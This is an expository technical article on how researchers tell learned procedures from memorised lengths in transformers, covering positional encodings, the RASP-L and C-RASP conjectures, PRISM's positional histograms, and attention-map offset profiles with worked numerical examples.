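# Reading Attention Maps and Positional Histograms to Tell Learned Procedures from Memorised Lengths

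## What it means to learn a procedure rather than a set of lengths

Length generalisation is the ability of a sequence model to give correct outputs on inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers study it mainly in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, using small synthetic tasks such as copying, sorting, adding and matching brackets, where the right answer is easy to work out at any length. A model that keeps working on longer inputs may have learned a general procedure for the task. Accuracy alone is often not enough to tell whether it has, so researchers also examine the model's attention patterns and, in some designs, a probability distribution it computes over positions.

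In the task of copying the symbol three places back, the right output after the string g k b r m is k. Two models could give identical, correct outputs on strings of up to 16 symbols but compute them differently. One applies "three back" everywhere, while the other has a separate answer for each trained position (at position 16 fetch position 13, at position 15 fetch position 12) and none for position 17. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a pair much like this, two small transformers that had to copy from three places back at every position. At length 48, one was still 100% correct and the other had fallen to 37%, close to the one third of positions that lay inside the trained range. The two models differed only in how position entered the computation.

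### Attention and position

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each position computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, using matrices whose entries come from training. To decide how much to draw on position $t$, a position multiplies its own query $q$ with the key $k_t$, which gives a score $\ell_t = q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

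$$a_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The position receives the weighted average of all the value vectors. The weights for all positions form a square table, the attention map, with one row for each attending position.

A head is one set of query, key and value matrices. A layer runs several heads side by side, usually followed by a small network that works on each position separately. A transformer stacks layers so that later layers can use the information that earlier ones have moved between positions. Models that generate text one token at a time also have a causal mask, a rule that no position may attend to later ones, which training does not change.

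Without a mask, attention ignores order because the scores depend only on what the vectors contain. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Such a model cannot represent a relation like "three places back", so most transformers add a positional encoding.

Absolute encodings add a vector for each token's position to the token's own vector. The original 2017 transformer computed these position vectors from sine waves, while later models such as GPT learned one per position, as *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) recounts. Relative encodings instead make the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. An early version, described in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), learns a vector for each distance and treats all distances beyond a limit as equal. Another, ALiBi, lowers the score steadily as the distance grows.

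Rotary encoding, or RoPE, turns queries and keys through angles proportional to their positions. If $R_n$ is the rotation for position $n$, the score between a query at $n$ and a key at $t$ is proportional to

$$(R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top R_{t-n}\, k$$

so only the distance $t-n$ remains. That settles less than it may seem to. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) notes that models with RoPE are in practice reliable only at distances that occurred in training.

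In models with no positional encoding, the causal mask supplies position indirectly, as *ConvPE* (2026) explains. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/7 at position 7 and 1/40 at position 40, and later layers can compute the position from that weight. Among the open language models that *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use RoPE in every layer, while SmolLM3 and Command R7B leave some layers without any encoding. Kimi K3 adds no explicit encoding to its attention queries and keys, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026). *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) presents evidence that in such mixed models, neighbouring layers pass relative position to the layers without an encoding. Many experiments on length generalisation use learned absolute position vectors, so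 their results apply only partly to these models.

### Procedures and memorised lengths

A procedure is a rule that gives the right output at every length, within stated limits of precision and memory. The definition needs these limits because real hardware stores numbers with finitely many digits, and because softmax divides a total weight of one among more positions as the input gets longer. A model has instead memorised lengths if its solution works only because the test lengths or positions match those seen in training. People use "memorising" for at least three different situations, which need different remedies.

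The simplest case is a model with untrained position vectors. If training stops at length 16, the learned vector for position 17 is never used in training. Singh and colleagues prove that such a vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. On longer inputs, attention then tends to stay on some position inside the trained range, which is known as position pinning. Neither stretching the trained table of vectors over the longer range nor reusing the last trained vector helped. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) had more success by changing the training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, they also used learned absolute vectors, but packed several examples into each training window and shifted them about so that every vector was trained. Their models generalised on several tasks.

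A lookup per length is a different fault. A large enough network can store a separate solution for every length up to a finite limit. All its position vectors may be well trained, but nothing connects the solution for length 16 with the one for length 17. Varied training lengths make it harder to fit the data this way. Zhou and colleagues saw no generalisation when they trained models to count from one number to another using sequences of a single length.

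A model can also learn a shortcut that fails only on rare inputs, such as a way of adding that handles short chains of carries but ignores long ones. Such a shortcut doesn't depend on the length of the input, so strictly speaking the model hasn't memorised lengths, but it hasn't learned a procedure either.

### What longer inputs can and cannot settle

Longer inputs are the usual test because they immediately separate the two copying models. The rule still applies at length 17, but the list of positions does not extend that far. A poor score is not conclusive, however. In a simpler version of the task, copying the preceding symbol, the rotary model of Singh and colleagues dropped from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48, although its attention still peaked at the right place in every run.

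A deeper problem with good scores is that a model can get them without having learned the procedure. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to accept a string if it contains at least $2^p$ letters a. A one-layer transformer that stores its numbers with $p$ bits can do this. With $p = 10$ the threshold is 1,024, so a model that rejects everything gives the same answers as this transformer on every string of up to 1,023 letters, and both would score perfectly in tests at length 500.

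Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can use the size of a transformer to compute a length at which it is safe to stop testing. This holds for transformers with two or more layers whose attention is not rounded to a fixed precision. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into small programs that a transformer can run, built so that a program accepts some string exactly when its equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so none can decide whether two of these programs ever disagree. With rounded attention, a safe length does exist, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the model.

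These statements are about whole classes of models. For a single model, examining its structure may make some testing unnecessary. For example, the RoPE equation above shows that a preference for one distance over another is the same at length 48 as at length 16. This is the main reason to look inside a model.

### The RASP-L conjecture

By 2023, experiments had shown that transformers trained on short additions failed on slightly longer ones, yet on other tasks they worked well past their training lengths. Zhou and colleagues at Apple proposed that the difference depends on how easily a transformer can represent the task. They built on RASP, a small programming language from 2021 that has no loops and whose operations mirror those of a transformer layer, which can change each position separately, or select positions by comparing keys with queries and combine their contents. RASP-L, the "learnable"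 version, also restricts arithmetic on positions. A program may compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it may not, for example, halve a position number, because vectors that support halving up to 20 have no natural extension to 50.

The conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to represent the rule for the next token at all lengths, the rule must have a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs.

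The first results fitted the prediction. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols all have short RASP-L programs, and models generalised on all four. Counting models trained on sequences of 60 or more were nearly perfect at 150. Addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and copying strings with repeats have no short program, and models failed on them. On addition and parity, they were no better than chance just five tokens past the training lengths. Changing the tasks gave more persuasive evidence. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order, with labels to mark which digits belong together, gives addition a short program, and most models trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers. But the tasks were few and hand-picked. Zhou and colleagues claimed only that RASP-L predicts success. They did not claim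 that the trained weights resemble the program, and they could not predict how far a model would generalise.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues soon raised doubts in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They expected large, randomly initialised transformers to mix many computations together chaotically, so having a short program would not guarantee that a task was easy to learn.

In *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Cheng (2025) replaced the hand-picked tasks with generated ones. Cheng combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 functions on binary strings, each in its shortest form, and trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. Accuracy on longer strings was almost always close to zero, partly because the models did not stop in time. On a version of the most-frequent-symbol task that requires the model to output the answer once for every input symbol,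 accuracy at lengths 41 to 50 was 0%, but rose to 93% when Cheng cut the output at the correct length.

Cheng's experiment does not justify the conclusion that the conjecture is wrong. The conjecture concerns the rule for producing the next token from everything written so far, whereas Cheng's programs turn a whole input string into a whole output string. A model that writes this output token by token has to find the matching place in the input each time, which can require the arithmetic on positions that RASP-L rules out. For example, copying a binary string is trivial as a whole-string program but, as a next-token rule, is one of the hard cases on Zhou's original list. The thesis is also inconsistent about its training lengths. The chapter on the experiments gives 21 to 30, while the discussion chapter counts that same range among the failures. The experiment still supports the narrower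 claim that a short program for the overall input–output map does not predict length generalisation.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer fitting all inputs up to a given length. The theorem uses a relative of RASP-L called C-RASP, whose basic operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. For instance, a C-RASP program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by verifying that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0.

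*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) has since compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories of what transformers can do with the results of real training. Models were trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on inputs up to size 256, with 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding and five random seeds for each. C-RASP predicted the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. The bar for success was low, since one good run was enough. On brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one seed of one combination succeeded.

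Two of the three misses were bracket tasks with limited nesting. A C-RASP program exists for these tasks, but models that learned the training lengths generalised poorly to longer ones. The third task was to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and output the symbol after it. C-RASP cannot do this at arbitrary lengths because it counts and does not match contents, yet models generalised in five of the 27 combinations. RASP-L has a ready-made function for this operation, so this miss is evidence against C-RASP but not against the older conjecture.

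How the task is posed also matters. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found length generalisation on formal languages with C-RASP programs, whereas Li and Cotterell (2025) had reported consistent failure. The results could differ because the earlier study included only three such languages, or because it trained models to classify strings instead of predicting the next token.

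### A solution that exists and a solution that training finds

The RASP-L conjecture starts from which solutions a transformer can represent. Training must still find such a solution among all those that fit the same short inputs, and Singh and colleagues note that a solution can exist without being selected. A prediction of failure can also be right for the wrong reason. C-RASP cannot express parity, but Altabaa and colleagues found that their models could not fit parity even on the training data. With 65,536 examples of just eight symbols, training accuracy stayed between 50% and 59%, which looks like an obstacle in the training process.

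Encoding relative position makes it possible for a model to learn a rule that transfers to new lengths, but doesn't ensure that it will. In a control experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the rotary encoding and removed the softmax step. The model was 96% accurate within the training lengths and 7% accurate at length 48, where guessing gives 5%. Its attention scores still depended only on distance, as the rotation guarantees. But training strings of at most 16 symbols constrain those scores only at the distances they contain, and at greater distances the fitted function could take almost any value.

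Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, tried to measure how hard a solution is to find. They calculated what share of a one-layer transformer's possible weight settings, within fixed bounds, solves a task on every input of length $n$. They then trained models on lengths up to 51 and tested them at ten times that maximum.

| Task | Share of weight settings that solve length $n$ | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
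|---|---|---|
| Output the first symbol | constant | 100% |
| Decide which of two symbols is more frequent | shrinks like $1/(n \log n)$ | 83% |
| Output the symbol at a requested position | shrinks like $1/n^3$ | 60% |
| Parity | zero once $n$ exceeds the network's width by more than one | not reported |

Guessing gives 50% on these tasks, so the models did barely better than chance at fetching a symbol from a requested position at longer lengths, although a solution exists and they had learned the shorter lengths. The calculation also suggests that this task is hard because the attention score has to peak at whichever position is requested, while the effect of small errors in the weights grows with the position number and with its square. When Zhu and Chiang redesigned the model so that the squared term no longer grew, accuracy rose to 85%. The measure does not fully account for training,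 which does not pick weights at random. For example, with a sine-wave encoding, the share for the majority task shrinks faster, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 88%.

### Two ways of looking inside

If researchers cannot tell from a test score or a proof that a solution exists which solution a model has, they have to examine the model itself. Attention maps are more widely available than positional histograms, since every transformer computes one for each head. For the copying task, a researcher can draw the map at lengths 16 and 48 and check whether the largest weight in each row is still three places back.

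The other reading is the positional histogram, a probability distribution over possible positions that the model updates at each token. Ordinary transformers do not have one. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) introduces a transformer that does, called PRISM, and compares the plotted histogram to a "program counter", the register that tracks a processor's place in a program. In a model that copies a string from left to right, the most probable position should move forward by one with each token it writes, even beyond the trained lengths.

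## How a model keeps a histogram over positions

PRISM adds a layer before an ordinary transformer to track positions. The layer runs many position trackers, which Lee calls cursors, in parallel (140 in most of the experiments). Some are used for the attention heads' queries and others for their keys. The state of a cursor after $t$ tokens is a histogram $h_t$ with $P$ entries that add up to one, where $h_t[i]$ is the probability that the cursor is at position $i$.

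A cursor's position is a count, and it need not match the token's place in the text. One of Lee's tasks is addition with every intermediate step written out, where each pair of digits takes five output tokens. A cursor that points to the current pair has to advance only once every five tokens. The training data contain no labels for cursor positions, so the model has to learn any such pattern from its errors in predicting tokens.

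### One update, step by step

At every token, each cursor's gates are set by a GRU, a small recurrent network that reads tokens in order and carries forward a state of 100 numbers. The reset gate gives the probability $r$ that the cursor returns to position 0. Three more gates give the probabilities that the cursor then increments by one place ($p_+$), decrements by one place ($p_-$) or stays still ($p_0$). The reset comes before the move, so a cursor that resets and then increments ends up at position 1.

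The update applies these probabilities to the whole histogram at once. Without a reset, each entry collects what stays in place and what arrives from its two neighbours:

$$h'[i] = (1-r)\left(p_0\,h_t[i] + p_+\,h_t[i-1] + p_-\,h_t[i+1]\right)$$

The reset then adds $r\,p_+$ to position 1 and $r\,(p_0+p_-)$ to position 0, since there is no position below 0. An advance from the last position leaves the cursor there. $P$ therefore limits how far a cursor can count, and Lee makes $P$ grow with the sequence length.

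The histogram adds together all histories that end in the same position, so the computation per token is only proportional to $P$. Tracking each history separately would be impractical, because each token allows six combinations of reset and move, which makes about 60 million histories after ten tokens.

Some query cursors also have a copy branch, which lets them jump to any position instead of just to 0. If $c_i$ is the probability of jumping to position $i$ and $c_{\text{none}}$ the probability of not jumping, the histogram becomes

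$$h''[i] = c_{\text{none}}\,h'[i] + c_i$$

The jump probabilities come from an attention step over earlier tokens, so the position can depend on the content of the text. This helps when the model receives 5839472 and the digit 3 and has to write 39472. Copying starts wherever the 3 is, and a reset to 0 would not reach it. Lee turned the branch on for one in five query cursors on this task, on reversing strings and on SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "walk around left thrice" into actions. The key cursors paired with them had fixed gates that always increment, so their plots are straight lines in every run, whatever the model has learned.

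The last step is sharpening. It raises every entry to a power $\gamma$ greater than one and rescales the result:

$$h_{t+1}[i] = \frac{h''[i]^\gamma}{\sum_j h''[j]^\gamma}$$

For cursors without a copy branch, $h''$ is $h'$. Each cursor learns its own $\gamma$, starting from 2. Lee included the step because small uncertainties add up. A cursor that advances correctly with probability 0.99 has only a 60% chance of making 50 correct moves in a row.

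The table shows one update of a cursor that is at position 4 with probability 0.8 and at position 5 with probability 0.2. The gates give the cursor a 10% chance of resetting. If it doesn't reset, it has a 90% chance of moving forward one position and a 10% chance of staying still. There is no copy branch, and $\gamma$ is 2.

| Position | Before | After the gates | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
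| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.666 | 0.918 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.162 | 0.054 |

The most probable position has moved from 4 to 5. Sharpening has also removed most of the 9% probability that the possible reset had placed at position 1.

### From the histogram to the attention score

Attention compares vectors, so PRISM has to turn each histogram into one. It uses the sine-wave position vectors of the 2017 transformer. The vector $f(k)$ for position $k$ contains $\sin(\omega_m k)$ and $\cos(\omega_m k)$ for a series of frequencies $\omega_m$, from 1 down to about one ten-thousandth. PRISM adds these vectors up, weighted by the histogram:

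$$e_t = \sum_{k} h_t[k]\, f(k)$$

For two definite positions $k$ and $l$, the product $f(k)\cdot f(l)$ equals $\sum_m \cos(\omega_m(k-l))$. It depends only on the distance between the positions and is largest when they are the same. For two histograms, the product is the average of this sum over all pairs of positions, weighted by their probabilities.

Each attention head then mixes the usual comparison of contents with the comparison of cursors. Leaving out some rescaling, the score between a query at token $t$ and a key at token $s$ is

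$$\mu\; q_t\cdot k_s \;+\; (1-\mu)\sum_c \alpha_c\; e^{\text{query}}_{t,c}\cdot e^{\text{key}}_{s,c}$$

where $c$ runs over the head's cursors, usually four. The model learns $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\alpha_c$, which cannot be negative. With $\mu=1$ the head ignores the cursors altogether. In a copying task, a key cursor could count 1, 2, 3 along the input while a query cursor starts again at the equals sign and counts 1, 2, 3 along the output. The fifth output token would then attend to the fifth input token, however long the string is.

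Lee considered feeding the average position into the sine waves instead, but rejected this because it discards too much information. If a cursor is equally likely to be at 2 or 8, its average position is 5, where it certainly isn't. The weighted sum avoids this problem because, on a scale where identical positions score 1, it scores about 0.87 against a key at 2 or 8 and 0.83 against a key at 5.

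The similarity also falls off slowly with distance, and two neighbouring positions still score about 0.97. The softmax can single out one token only if $\alpha_c$ is large enough to magnify differences of a few hundredths, although Lee describes a sharp peak at distance zero. A head with a small $\alpha_c$ would spread its attention widely even if both cursors were exactly right, so a correct histogram does not ensure a correct attention map.

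### Earlier models with a movable position

Lee calls the update a histogram filter, a term from robotics. *Differentiable Particle Filters*, a 2018 paper on estimating hidden states, credits Jonschkowski and Brock with the first version that a network could learn end to end.

*Differentiable Particle Filters* describes a histogram filter as a Bayes filter that represents its belief as a histogram. The filter shifts the probabilities when a robot moves and reweights them when a sensor reading arrives.

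The shift and the sharpening formula predate PRISM. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a neural network connected to a memory with 128 slots. A read or write head holds a probability for each slot. At every step the network can blend these probabilities with the result of a search by content, then shift them by −1, 0 or +1, then sharpen them. The first two operations resemble PRISM's copy branch and its movement gates. Graves and colleagues added the third because a single shift with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spreads one slot's probability over three slots. Their network computes a new $\gamma$ at every step, whereas a PRISM cursor has one value for the whole sequence. Their slots also form a ring, so a head that passes the last slot returns to the first and overwrites its contents.

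After the network was trained to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, plots of the head probabilities showed the write head focusing on a single slot and moving one slot per step. The read head later visited the same slots in the same order. From these plots, Graves and colleagues wrote out the copying procedure as a short program that writes each vector to the next slot, returns to the start, and reads the vectors back in order. For a sorting task, they suspected that the network used each item's priority to choose where to write it. They tested this by fitting a linear function of priority to the observed slots, and found a close match.

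In a task that required several copies of a sequence, the read head looped through the memory correctly, but beyond the eleventh copy the network produced an end marker after every repetition. Its way of counting repetitions did not extend past the trained maximum of ten, and the plots did not reveal this.

In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019) replaced the free-form distribution with a bell curve over the input. Their recurrent networks compute the curve's centre from the average position attended at the previous step, a number of steps to add, and an optional term for pointing a given fraction of the way through the input. A function pushes the number of steps towards a whole number. Positions run from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, whatever the length. A second mechanism, attention by content, can take over when needed.

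Because the model computes these quantities separately, a researcher can see how it arrived at each position. The test task was to apply a list of lookup tables in sequence to a three-bit string. In a harder version, irrelevant tables came first and an exclamation mark showed where the real list began. Training examples had at most four real tables. On an example with eight, the model attended to the bits by location, then spent three steps finding the first real table by content, though one would have been enough. From then on, it added one to the previous position at each step.

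The correct attention pattern is known for this task, so Dubois and colleagues could also score the model's attention. Averaged over three versions of the task, the squared error of that attention rose from 2.1 at trained lengths to 6.7 with five extra tables, while the error of transformer-style attention rose from 2.8 to 13.9. On the simplest version, the model often stopped too early, though its output up to that point was correct. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the output network keeps its own count of steps and becomes more likely to stop once the count passes the trained range. If so, the model stopped early because its stopping rule did not carry over to longer inputs, even though its position rule did.

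Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023), in *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, looked for weak points in this design and suspected, among others, the gate that multiplies the previous position before the model adds a step. When learned, such a gate never quite reaches 1. If its value is 0.999, a tracker that starts at zero and adds one each time is 0.05 places short after ten steps and almost five places short after a hundred.

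Their OneStep model removes the gate and limits each move to between zero and one place. Trained to copy 5 to 10 symbols, it was 100% accurate at length 100, while location attention's accuracy fell from 99.8% at length 15 to 0% at length 30. Restoring the old reference point, including the gate, reduced OneStep's accuracy to 1.4% at length 30. Restoring the function that favours whole steps was even worse, reducing accuracy to 6.9% at length 15, although whole steps should prevent drift. Accuracy on altered models is a stronger test of what a component does than a plot, but it doesn't show where attention went when a model failed.

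OneStep cannot skip ahead, so it failed to reduce each run of repeated digits to a single digit. PRISM's cursors also move at most one place unless they reset or jump, but a key cursor might avoid this problem by learning to stand still during a run, which gives all the run's tokens the same position.

### Drift and false certainty

Suppose a cursor should advance at every token, its gates give 0.99 to an increment and 0.01 to keeping still, and there is no sharpening. After $n$ tokens the right position is $n$, and the histogram is a binomial distribution:

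$$h_n[i] = \binom{n}{i}\,0.99^{\,i}\;0.01^{\,n-i}$$

Its mode is the whole-number part of $0.99\,(n+1)$, with a tie when that product is itself a whole number.

| Tokens | Probability of the right position | Probability of one place behind | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.091 | right |
| 40 | 0.669 | 0.270 | right |
| 98 | 0.373 | 0.370 | right |
| 99 | 0.370 | 0.370 | tie |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.370 | one behind |
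| 200 | 0.134 | 0.271 | two behind |

If training stopped at length 40, the histogram's mode would be right at every trained length and at length 80, but wrong at 100. The cursor applies the same rule at every length, but not precisely enough to work on arbitrarily long inputs. So we can't conclude from a failure at length 100 that the model memorised lengths, or from perfect accuracy up to 40 that it would work at 100.

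Whether the lag does harm depends on the key cursor. If the key cursor counts with the same 0.99, both fall behind equally and still match. If it advances exactly one place per token, like the fixed key cursors in Lee's experiments with the copy branch, the query eventually points to the wrong token.

Sharpening removes this kind of drift. With $\gamma=2$ and the same gates, the probability of being one place behind settles at about one in ten thousand, however long the sequence gets.

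Sharpening also makes mistakes look certain. Suppose an ambiguous token leaves a cursor with 60% at position 7 and 40% at position 8, and the cursor then stays still. Three updates with $\gamma=2$ change the split to 69:31, then 84:16, then 96:4. Lee proves that, in general, $n$ sharpenings with no movement in effect raise each original probability to the power $\gamma^n$, here $2^3=8$. If the right position was 8, the histogram now puts 96% on the wrong one. Moving forward with certainty doesn't help, because both peaks shift together and the larger one keeps growing.

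In robotics, a Bayes filter becomes more certain by multiplying its histogram by the likelihood of a new observation. Sharpening with $\gamma=2$ instead multiplies the histogram by itself, as if the existing belief were a second, independent piece of evidence. New information can enter only through the gates and the copy branch.

A slip like this would put every later output one place off. Graves and colleagues saw this kind of error when their network tried to copy 120 vectors. It wrote one vector twice, so every later vector came one step late. The output alone does not show whether the read head caused the error.

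### What the mode leaves out

Lee's cursor plots for copying, reversing and finding substrings show only the mode of each histogram, which makes them easy to read because a correct cursor traces a simple line. But the line looks the same at 40 tokens and at 98 in the table above, even though the correct position's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to less than half a point. Plotting the mode's probability as well would reveal the problem well within the trained lengths. This check is less useful with sharpening, because a wrong position can also reach 96%.

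The mode also hides second peaks. A histogram with 51% at position 12 and 49% at position 30 gives the same dot as one with 99% at position 12. The attention score uses the whole histogram, so the first cursor favours keys at both positions almost equally. A small change in the gates could then move the mode by 18 positions, which would look like a sudden failure even though the second peak was already there.

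Even the full histogram does not record how a cursor moved. If a cursor is equally likely to be at 4 or 5 and then is certain to advance one place, it becomes equally likely to be at 5 or 6. Lee's formula for recovering the distance moved from the two histograms multiplies their entries as if the earlier and later positions were independent. Here it wrongly gives a 25% chance of no movement and a 25% chance of moving two places. The gates are a better source for the distance moved.

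The choice of cursor to plot also matters, because with 140 cursors, one may follow the expected line by chance or without affecting the output. The learned values of $\mu$ and $\alpha_c$ give a first indication of whether a head uses a cursor at all.

### What the design guarantees and what training supplies

PRISM applies the same update formula at every token and has no separate parameters for each position, so it avoids the untrained position vectors that made one of Singh and colleagues' copying models fail. The sine waves are defined for every position, and when two cursors each have all their probability in one place, their comparison depends only on the distance between them. These properties hold before any training, up to the limit set by $P$.

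Learned gates decide where a cursor goes. The GRU that produces them carries a state from token to token, and that state can change as the sequence gets longer. If it drifted after 60 tokens so that the probability of an increment fell from 0.99 to 0.4, the cursor would start to lag even though the update formula stayed the same. The sharpening powers, the weights $\alpha_c$, the mixing value $\mu$ and the comparison of contents are also learned, and all of them, like the gates, are learned only from short sequences.

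In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, Faria and Candido Junior (2026) show how much can depend on the learned part. They trained Neural Turing Machines on six tasks with inputs of up to 40 tokens, using ten seeds per task, and tested them on inputs of 41 to 120. At least one run on every task was perfect, so the design can work at these lengths. But only 35% of all runs were perfect, even though every run used the same rules for shifting and sharpening.

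They also tested a simplified version whose heads move only by shifting. Instead of a sharpening step, it sets shift probabilities below a threshold to zero after training. A threshold of 0.02 would make the 0.99 cursor above always advance, but no small threshold can correct a gate that puts most of its probability on the wrong move. In this version, 55% of runs were perfect, and those that failed tended to fail more abruptly. Faria and Candido Junior suggest that the threshold may not fully stop errors from accumulating.

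## Turning attention maps into measurements

For most transformers, researchers have only attention maps to examine, and there are many of them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 maps for every input. For a 48-token input, each map contains 1,176 weights that the causal mask doesn't force to zero. Reducing each map to a few numbers lets researchers compare heads, input lengths and stages of training without judging every map by eye.

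### The offset profile

The first step is to choose the query positions. For copying from three places back, these are the positions from 4 onwards, since earlier ones have nothing to copy. For a task with a written answer, they are the positions from which the model predicts the answer's tokens.

Averaging the map over many random inputs gives a mean weight $\bar a_{i,j}$ from each query position $i$ to each key position $j$. The next step replaces key positions with offsets, where the offset $\Delta=i-j$ is the distance from the query back to the key:

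$$p(\Delta)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\bar a_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of chosen query positions, and weights at positions before the start of the input count as zero. We call $p$ the offset profile. For a head that copies from three places back, it peaks at $\Delta=3$.

Four numbers summarise a profile or a single row of the map: the location of the peak, its height, the entropy and the number of keys above a threshold such as 0.1. The entropy of a row is

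$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{i,j}\ln a_{i,j}$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one key gets all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ keys share it equally. A head that splits its weight equally between two keys has an entropy of about 0.69, and so does a head that puts 0.9 on one key and spreads the rest evenly over 40 others. Counting the keys with weight above 0.1 distinguishes these heads, since the first has two and the second has one.

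The height and location of an attention peak can change independently as inputs get longer. If the right key's score exceeds every other score by 5, its softmax weight is 0.91 among 16 keys and 0.76 among 48, though the peak is on the right key in both cases.

In language models, attention to the first token often distorts these numbers. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention went to the first token of the sentence, apparently by default when nothing else was relevant. They excluded it. Otherwise, a head at position 100 that gave 57% to the first token and the rest to its neighbour would have an average attention distance of 57 tokens. However, models without a positional encoding can use the weight on the first token to work out position, so excluding it may discard the mechanism under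 study.

### A five-token map by hand

Take two heads with a causal mask. One attends one place back and the other always attends to position 2. Each puts 0.8 on its target and divides the rest equally among the other permitted keys. Rows are queries, columns are keys, and the first row has only one permitted key:

$$\text{one back: }\begin{pmatrix}1&&&&\\0.80&0.20&&&\\0.10&0.80&0.10&&\\0.07&0.07&0.80&0.07&\\0.05&0.05&0.05&0.80&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

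$$\text{always position 2: }\begin{pmatrix}1&&&&\\0.20&0.80&&&\\0.10&0.80&0.10&&\\0.07&0.80&0.07&0.07&\\0.05&0.80&0.05&0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The third rows are identical because position 2 is one back from position 3. A researcher who checked only the query at position 3 could not tell the heads apart.

For the head that always attends to position 2, the weights at offset 1 in rows 2 to 5 are 0.20, 0.80, 0.07 and 0.05, which average 0.28. Averaging by column instead of by offset gives the same map in absolute coordinates.

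| Head | Offsets 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One back | 0.10, **0.80**, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.28, 0.24, 0.22, 0.01 |
| Always position 2 | 0.25, 0.28, 0.24, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.10, **0.80**, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 |

Each head has a sharp peak in one coordinate system and an almost flat profile in the other. But both offset profiles are highest at offset 1, so a reader who looked only at the peak's location would label both heads "one back". The peak heights, 0.80 and 0.28, distinguish the two heads.

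The order of the calculation also matters. If we compute the entropy of each row and then average, both heads score 0.66, since their rows are equally sharp. If we first average the rows by offset and then compute the entropy, they score 0.73 and 1.43. Only the second calculation tests whether the head keeps the same offset from row to row.

### Shapes to expect from common tasks

The offset profile suits tasks in which the correct key stays a fixed distance from the query. For other tasks, the expected shape can be derived from the token positions. Suppose a model reads $n$ symbols and a separator, then writes its answer one token at a time. It predicts the $k$-th answer token from position $i=n+k$.

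| Task | Position $j$ of the right key | What stays constant | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from three places back | $i-3$ | $i-j=3$ | diagonal |
| Copy the whole string | $k$ | $i-j=n$ | diagonal, at a distance that depends on $n$ |
| Reverse the string | $n+1-k$ | $i+j=2n+1$ | anti-diagonal |
| Sort the string | depends on the symbols | nothing | no fixed line |

Whole-string copying has what *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls growing offsets. The offset is constant within one input, but pooling inputs of different lengths blurs the peak in the offset profile. In reversal, the offset is 1 for the first answer token, then 3, then 5, so the profile of a perfect reversing head is spread over all the odd offsets. For reversal, it makes more sense to average along lines of constant $i+j$.

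Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, automated the choice of lines in the attention maps of small transformers trained on arithmetic. They averaged the attention scores over training examples, then along every diagonal, anti-diagonal and vertical line, and kept only the lines that passed a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of the line averages. In one task, the model added one to a number and wrote the result starting from the last digit. Each output digit depends on the matching input digit, which should produce an anti-diagonal in the attention from output to input. It also depends on the previous output digit, in case there is a carry, which should produce a line just below the main diagonal in the attention from output to output. The trained model showed these lines up to the training length.

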